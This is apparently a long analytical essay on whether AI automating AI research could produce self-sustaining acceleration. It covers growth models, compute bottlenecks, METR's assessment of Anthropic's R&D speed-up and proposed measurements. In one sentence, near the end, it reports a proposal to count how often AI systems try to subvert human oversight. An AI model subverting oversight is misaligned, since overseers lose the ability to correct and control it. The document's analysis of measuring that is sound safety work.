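Aghion and colleagues' example fixes the yearly pace of automation in advance. If better AI instead takes over the remaining tasks faster, automation becomes part of the feedback loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that research can then keep accelerating even though people always have some tasks left, provided the human share shrinks fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

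Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon* to estimate how fast the human share shrinks. The horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that research, like METR's test set, contains many short tasks and few long ones. On that assumption, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do, so three doublings would leave people with about 6 or 7 per cent of their earlier share.

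About 46 per cent of the growth in the time horizon came from better software and the rest from more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the time horizon would double roughly every nine months instead of every four. Tadepalli allows for this and still finds that capability grows more than fast enough for acceleration. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the ceiling set by people's tasks doubles about 3.45 times, and acceleration requires more than one doubling.

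Automating more tasks spreads the same chips over more work, so a higher ceiling must be accompanied by gains in AI efficiency that let each chip do more research. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect published estimates.

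Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. That conclusion assumes that a task's length is a good measure of how hard it is to automate. Deciding which of two odd results deserves a follow-up may take a scientist only five minutes but may be harder for AI than a week of programming. If so, the human share could stop shrinking while the time horizon kept growing. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models.

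Other models suggest further reasons why automation might outpace the cost disease. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task as they accumulate data on it. When tasks are complements, investment goes mainly to tasks with little data, so machines improve where they are weakest. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), progress in each research field helps the others, and growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Both results depend on their models' assumptions, and neither is a measurement of AI research.

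### Human judgement

Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In AI research, people also have to check what agents produce, and this work can grow with the agents' output. A team that can check ten proposed changes a day will fall behind if its agents write a hundred.

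Burtsev's model multiplies the possible feedback by the fraction that survives review, testing and use in the next system. Suppose AI's contributions would give a feedback ratio of 1.5 if they all got through, which is above the threshold of 1. If only 60 per cent of the gain survives, the ratio is 0.9 and the acceleration fades. The fraction can be high even with people involved, if they assess the work efficiently, and low in a fully automated process if most results fail their tests.

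Better automated tests would reduce how much people have to check, but they would not determine which questions are worth asking. As the earlier disagreement about research taste suggests, nobody knows how long people will be needed to make that choice. If AI takes it over, the bottleneck may move to the machines that run the experiments.

### Compute for experiments

An idea for training a better model is hard to assess without training one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10 per cent. Thousands of automated researchers on the same chips would have many more ideas but little extra capacity to test them. They might still make better use of each experiment, so the severity of the bottleneck depends on how easily research labour can substitute for compute.

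Whitfill and Wu estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected figures on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Their method relies on prices. If the two inputs substitute easily, a company should use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The equation is

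$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. They estimate $\sigma$ at 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate the inputs are strong substitutes, and a shortage of compute need not stop an intelligence explosion.

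But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may be too small to reveal much about today's largest models. In their other version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. They estimate $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, research needs researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without more large experiments would add nothing to progress.

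The two versions disagree because they measure the price of different inputs. Companies' spending on compute grew relative to wages. One version uses the price of a single calculation, which fell sharply over the period, so the shift in spending suggests that compute substitutes well for labour. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose even relative to wages because models grew so quickly. That companies still spent a larger share on these experiments suggests that they can't easily do without them.

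A statistical argument favours the frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, the estimate should hardly change when the calculation also accounts for the size of the largest models, but it changes completely. The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. With a different calculation it falls to 0.89, and a value below 1 means that the inputs are complements.

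The frontier version has a more serious problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of possible frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and an input that never varies is a poor basis for estimating how companies respond to its price. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

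I don't think these results favour either side much, but they do show that the answer depends on whether research needs experiments that grow along with the largest models. If researchers can predict the results of large experiments from ones a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind wouldn't change the elasticity, but AI that kept getting better at such predictions could keep relieving the bottleneck.

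### Compute for training

Small experiments may fail to reveal the most valuable ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7.

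Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at different scales. LSTMs were the standard language models before 2017, and transformers are the design behind nearly all current ones. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to typical large models of 2023, they estimate that the switch to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from cut it by another factor of 3.7.

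By this estimate, algorithms improved efficiency about 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The large figures are uncertain because the estimates for 2023 extrapolate a long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues also stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning. But the gap between the two designs was already widening in their experiments.

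If this pattern continues, a limit on compute would both reduce the benefit of algorithms that work best at large scale and make them harder to discover. An idea might make a small model worse and a large one better. A laboratory that ran only small tests would reject such an idea, and a million automated researchers limited to the same tests could make the same mistake.

The finding also makes the measured rate of algorithmic progress less reliable. If ever larger transformers all use the same improved design, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year because the models are getting bigger, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, a growth rate of zero. An estimate of the return to research that uses the 63 per cent figure would attribute to research some progress that came from buying more chips.

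### Data

A shortage of good data could also limit capability, even if a company had plenty of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite some researchers who expect high-quality data to run short, and others who argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

Estimates of the gain from better training data vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. The makers of a newer collection claim a tenfold gain. AI can help to select text, and it can produce practice problems where a program can check the answers. It helps less when the data come from slow experiments or from tracking customers over several years. Data may therefore be a weaker bottleneck for improving code than for improving business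 strategy, but I know of no estimate of how much it would slow an automated research programme.

### The wait for a new model

An improvement speeds up later research only once researchers or their agents can use it. Developers may first have to train a new model, test it and fit it into their tools. In Burtsev's model, this delay limits how fast gains can multiply. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the feedback ratio and $\tau$ (tau) is the delay, the growth rate of a small gain can never exceed

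$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

In the earlier example, with a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the doubling time is at least ten months. Shortening the delay to three months reduces that minimum to about five months. Raising the ratio to 2 and keeping the six-month delay reduces it to six months.

Unlike a shortage of judgement or compute, the delay slows the loop without weakening it. A company can also start using some improvements, such as a better scheduling rule or faster low-level code, without training a new model, as Google did with several of AlphaEvolve's results. The delay may then be days instead of the months that are more likely for a new model.

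### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of model development much sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a *growth spurt*, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, and the compute each one needs adds to the total. If their efficiencies are $A_1$ and $A_2$, the overall efficiency $A$ is given by

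$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Let both start at 2, so that $A$ is 1. AI then keeps doubling $A_2$ but can't improve $A_1$:

| $A_1$ | $A_2$ | Overall efficiency | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 8 | 1.60 | 20 per cent |
| 2 | 16 | 1.78 | 11 per cent |
| 2 | 32 | 1.88 | 6 per cent |

Overall efficiency never reaches 2, however large $A_2$ becomes. At the start, the process AI can improve uses half of the compute. By the last row it uses only about 6 per cent, so improving it further does little for the next model and adds little to the feedback loop. A loop that starts above the threshold can therefore fall below it even though AI remains just as good at improving $A_2$.

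The spurt ends sooner if the process has a natural limit, as with the earlier example of low-level chip code that already runs at half its maximum speed. If $A_2$ represents that code, overall efficiency rises from 1 to 1.33 and no further, however quickly AI finds the best possible version.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with code that runs finished models, and less with new model designs, which need expensive experiments. A spurt of progress is therefore most likely in the easily checked parts. Progress can pick up again if AI learns to improve the slower process. In the table, doubling $A_1$ after the last row would raise overall efficiency from 1.88 to about 3.56, a much larger gain than the last three doublings of $A_2$ combined.

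## How strong the loop is in AI research today

Three very different figures circulated in the autumn of 2026 for how far AI had sped up AI research. Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Economists calculated that the feedback loop was still too weak to keep accelerating by itself. The figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things:

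- **Uplift** is the factor by which AI raises the output of a person or team. Measuring it takes a comparison of similar work with and without AI, preferably one in which chance decides who uses AI.
- **Speed-up** is how much faster a company or a whole field makes progress. Measuring it takes a consistent yardstick over several years, and some way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and chips.
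- **Self-sustaining acceleration** depends on how much a further improvement in AI would add to research if staff and compute stayed fixed.

A large uplift in researchers' productivity may speed up research only a little, because a programmer who works ten times faster still has to wait for the training run. Even if a company doubles its pace of research, each new model may not speed up research enough to keep the pace rising.

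### Trials and surveys of developers

METR ran the best-known experiment on uplift in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. According to METR's summary, the developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI. They had expected to take 24 per cent less time, and outside experts had predicted 38 to 39 per cent less. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

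The trial tested tools that are long out of date. One participant wrote soon afterwards, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. This developer had also kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Such choices have made the trial hard to repeat. METR (2026) tried, and reported in February that 30 to 50 per cent of the developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and some of the keenest AI users. METR concluded that its new estimate probably understated how much AI helps, and expected the problem to get worse as AI improved.

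A survey avoids this problem, but it relies on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues summarise the answers as a self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Participants in the 2025 trial couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower, so such answers need independent support. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) likewise criticised the company's own staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, and found that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

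### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared programs. According to the essay, people copied short snippets from a chatbot into their editors until 2025, whereas Anthropic's agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a separate survey for the model Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated their uplift at about 4x, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate.

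Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in July to estimate the uplift indirectly. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning and review, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that other work. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would at most double the code they produce. An eightfold rise means the other work can't be a strict bottleneck, unless much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

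If the extra code were just as useful, and coding started at half of the engineers' time, the previous section's formula for combining research inputs would turn the eightfold rise into an uplift of about 2.7 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 2.8 with an elasticity of 1 and 2.9 with an elasticity of 2. The starting share matters much more than the elasticity here. If coding started at only a fifth of the time, the uplift would be about 1.5 with an elasticity of 1.

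The weak point is the assumption that the code is equally useful. One reader replied to Kwa that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but that it finds good ones about as often as before. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with when each one took a day, and a language model may use more lines than a person for the same job. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The figures show that Anthropic's engineers work very differently from two years ago, but they don't measure how much more research gets done.

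Figures for AI's share of the work have a similar defect. By August, Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development on models, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it had been doing almost none of this work from start to finish earlier in the year. But as a comment on Redwood Research's blog points out, such shares don't account for how AI changes which work a company does. If Claude runs a thousand small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share rises even if the company learns little from them. OpenAI's "research intern" label is even less of a measurement, since it describes the kind of task a system can do, not how much faster research goes.

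Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers is more informative, because judgement is one of the likely bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made better decisions than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. But Anthropic chose which decisions to compare, and picking the better next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which project to start.

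### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Uplift figures don't measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure this inside a company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw data that AI companies normally keep secret. According to a summary that thezvi quotes, this data included benchmark scores for internal models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

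The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR plotted each model's score against time and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes the newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an article in The Indian Express, lists three of these unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

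*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidence interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, so it understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable assumptions, such as how difficulty varies between tasks, give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR suggests two explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

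Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It based this judgement partly on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team agreed with it, but not all.

#### One jump or a new trend

The philosopher Toby Ord made the strongest public criticism. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

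If Ord is right, later models should return to the old slope. Brinsa reports that METR found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump because of the newer unreleased models' scores. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding when he checked it against public data, but was convinced. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. He may well be right, but the published scores alone support a speed-up of between 1.4 and 2, and readers who prefer the higher figure have to rely partly on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

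### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Training compute kept growing, but no faster than before. METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. It has substantial uncertainty about this figure and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

On the simplest reading, the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, so without AI the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. The timing supports a large role for AI, since the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, as 80,000 Hours notes. A hiring spree or a single breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but is less likely to have kept it going for a year.

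AI may have contributed to the speed-up by making ideas quicker to implement. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Interviewees told METR that AI mostly assists people and does not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

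The figure of 12 also comes from this investigation. It is the approximate average from informal Slack polls in October, in which employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model raised their productivity. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because personal productivity is not the same as company progress. If the answers were accurate, most of the productivity gain would not translate into faster model development. The bottlenecks in the previous section could explain this, but employees may also have exaggerated their gains.

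METR also looked for those bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. This is directly relevant to the dispute over compute, which public data can't resolve. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether researchers have found ways to learn more from small experiments or the company just has enough chips for another year.

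### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from it that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR warned that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

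Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to tell by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially valuable and could show other companies how to go faster, which he said would make the risks worse. He also promised an analysis from Anthropic within weeks.

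That defence is reasonable for a training method but weaker for a ratio or a growth rate, which would help outsiders estimate the loop's strength without revealing to a competitor how to build anything. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

METR does not take payment for its assessments, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that METR favoured the company, and its conclusion was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public estimate.

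#### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in capabilities. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said the acceleration was still below a factor of 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators stood at 1.97. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

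On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment, which it held with some uncertainty, that the newly released Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the whole research programme.

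#### Progress on tasks with clear answers

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. The shadow evaluations showed that good scores on such tasks don't guarantee good open-ended research, so the index could overstate how much more useful the models have become. It could also understate this, because once a model gets nearly every question in a benchmark right, further improvement hardly raises its score. 80,000 Hours notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve some of the most famous open problems.

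The index can also miss a gain in research ability. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8 per cent on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for Mythos Preview. This may be because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and did not give it every general skill. If so, AI's ability to do AI research, which strengthens the loop, can rise faster than the index.

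### Testing for self-sustaining acceleration

A factor of 2 is a convenient line for a safety policy, but it has no special place in the equations of the feedback loop. The threshold there depends on what further improvements in AI add to research. Cunningham and colleagues published a rough calibration in September 2026, using the public Epoch Capabilities Index. They split the loop into three factors, and their product has to exceed 1:

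$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

The first factor is the return to research, $r$, which they set at 1. The second, $u$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. The third, $c$, is the number of points the index gains when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.72-fold (a factor of $e$). They estimate $c$ at 6.5, so a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

With these values, the condition becomes

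$$u > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

To reach the threshold, the 4.5 index points that come from a doubling of efficiency must together double research effort. Each point therefore has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent, or closer to 17 per cent with compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to it made the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

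To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. At that time no study had shown a clear uplift for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported an uplift of 4. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives

$$u = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

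or about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the uplift would have had to be nearly 12.

#### Why 9 per cent may be too high or too low

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average for the period. It is based on self-reported uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues think is overstated. It also counts staff productivity alone, although research needs compute too. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff also account for a third of research effort, the 9 per cent falls to 3 per cent. The self-reported uplift and the 16 points also refer to different models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 respectively.

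But the average may be too low for the newest models, because the effect of each point has probably been growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's Slack polls also suggest a growing effect, though they are weak evidence. If productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October, and the two models were no more than 4.5 points apart, the rate was above 15 per cent per point. This again assumes that staff productivity is a reasonable proxy for total research effort.

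The threshold itself is just as uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. The next table keeps $c$ at 6.5 and assumes that research effort triples every year, then uses the different estimates of algorithmic progress from earlier:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per index point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42 per cent |
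| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

If the highest estimate is right, 9 per cent is already enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate $c$ from how scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise scores in the same way. That assumption may not hold, because Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements work best at large scale.

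Spending offers another way to estimate $u$. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how strongly research effort responds to having more of them. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by the extent to which better models can substitute for more copies, which older studies put at 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. Even at 0.3, the company would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At 0.15, it couldn't reach the threshold even if it spent the whole budget on them.

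Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise for its coding agents, but the share may have been tiny before the rise and may still be small.

### How progress can double below the threshold

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal while people keep adding staff and chips. With the values from the calibration, the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Suppose that growth in staff and compute would by itself raise the index by 10 points a year. Those 10 points make research more productive, which eventually adds another 5.6 points. The 5.6 points add a further 3.2, and so on. The total is

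$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.56} \approx 23$$

points a year, so capabilities grow about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop. At a strength of 1 the sum has no limit, which is why 1 is the threshold.

METR's estimate of a doubling is therefore compatible with the calibration. The close match between 2.3 and 2 is partly luck, because the full multiplication takes years to build up and the 9 per cent figure is very uncertain. If each point added only 3 per cent, the loop would raise the pace by about a quarter, and METR's finding would need another explanation, such as a recent strengthening of the loop.

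We can also estimate the loop's strength from METR's figures. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, and the effect had fully built up, its strength would be about 0.4. If the effect is still building up, the loop is stronger, so a measured doubling could come from a loop either below or above the threshold.

The two pieces of work also cover different periods and companies. The calibration averages over the time since February 2025 and uses released models, while METR's comparison includes internal models from the autumn of 2026. Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the calibration, works at METR, so the two do not come from rival groups. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They think it is more likely to come first in easily checked abilities, such as programming, than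 in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs.

### The data that would settle the matter

Cunningham and colleagues consider three unknowns most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and how much AI contributes to research directly, for example its share of technical advances. Companies could publish most of this without describing any training methods. METR has seen Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on agents, so at least one company has much of the necessary data.

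Chan and colleagues propose a broader set of measurements. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. This share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, although it also rises when a company runs bigger experiments. Another is how researchers divide their time. If a researcher who used to write code now spends most of the day checking agents' work, checking has become the new bottleneck, which a productivity survey might not show. Chan and colleagues also want companies to count how often AI systems try to subvert human oversight, and to track whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research. They recommend that outside organisations collect some of the data, because companies have reasons to publish only favourable results.

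The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which a company randomly gave some research teams more staff or compute and compared their progress, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this to be expensive. They suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would have the same weaknesses as other self-reports, but it would cover the team's results instead of the individual's speed.

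To measure $u$, a company could give similar teams different generations of AI and keep everything else the same. If the models were only one point apart, ordinary variation between projects could easily hide the difference between a rate of 9 per cent and one of 15 per cent. With models six points apart, the team with the better model should be about 1.7 times as productive if the true rate is 9 per cent, and about 2.5 times if it is at the 15 per cent threshold. The company would have to score finished research rather than lines of code, and run the trial long enough to include the wait for experiments. It would also have to assign the projects itself, so that researchers couldn't hold back the ones they didn't want to do with the older model.

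## From faster AI research to faster innovation elsewhere

Anthropic's figures describe one company's work on its own models. Faster AI research at Anthropic would help medicine, materials science and energy only if the resulting AI were also better at work in those fields, much of which involves patients or building sites instead of code.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues call a capability *narrow* if it helps to improve AI algorithms and *broad* if it raises economic output. Rewriting chip code to speed up training is a narrow capability, and running a clinical trial is a broad one. The loop inside AI research needs only the narrow kind, because better algorithms can make AI better at finding algorithms even if nobody uses AI for anything else. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this division is a strong simplification. An agent that writes good training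 code can probably write good accounting software too.

Broad capabilities accelerate as well only if enough of each gain in algorithmic efficiency keeps reaching them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total feedback inside AI research, and let $s$ be the percentage change in this pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The condition is then

$$\varepsilon + s > 1$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1.1, just above the threshold, so that each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow about 7 per cent faster. Suppose also that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency at first makes AI 0.5 per cent better at medical research. If this pass-through stays at 0.5, $s$ is zero and medical ability accelerates along with the algorithms. But if the remaining medical problems need data that nobody has collected, $s$ might be −0.3. The pass-through would then shrink by 19 per cent with each doubling of efficiency,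 and medical ability would grow 13 per cent more slowly each time (1.07 × 0.81 ≈ 0.87), even as progress on algorithms kept speeding up.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up easily checked work first. If so, it might solve old mathematical puzzles and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields move slowly. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that pattern. But a narrow system might also discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would help most where data are scarce.

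### Feedback between research fields

AI research also depends on progress elsewhere, most obviously in chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research fields, in which discoveries and automation in one field make research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if these two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money, requiring that each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually return more than a dollar of output.

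Here is an example with two fields and invented numbers:

| A 1 per cent advance in | Increases discovery in AI software by | Increases discovery in chips by |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | 0.8 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Chips | 0.3 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

Progress in each field would slow down in isolation, because each field's effect on its own research is below 1. If software is to keep improving by 12 per cent a year, its yearly output of discoveries must also grow by 12 per cent a year. Software's own progress supplies 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 points of that growth, and chips must supply the other 2.4. Chips therefore have to improve by 2.4 ÷ 0.3 = 8 per cent a year.

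Software progress of 12 per cent a year adds 0.5 × 12 = 6 percentage points to the annual growth of chip discoveries. Each 1 per cent of progress in chips takes 0.6 points off that growth, so the 6 points can sustain chip improvement of 10 per cent a year. This is more than the 8 per cent needed to sustain software's pace, so software progress speeds up, which in turn speeds up chip research, and both fields keep accelerating. If a 1 per cent advance in chips increased software discovery by only 0.2 per cent, sustaining software's pace would require chips to improve by 12 per cent a year, and both fields would slow down.

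For two fields that would each slow down in isolation, the general condition is

$$b_{12}\, b_{21} > (1-b_{11})(1-b_{22})$$

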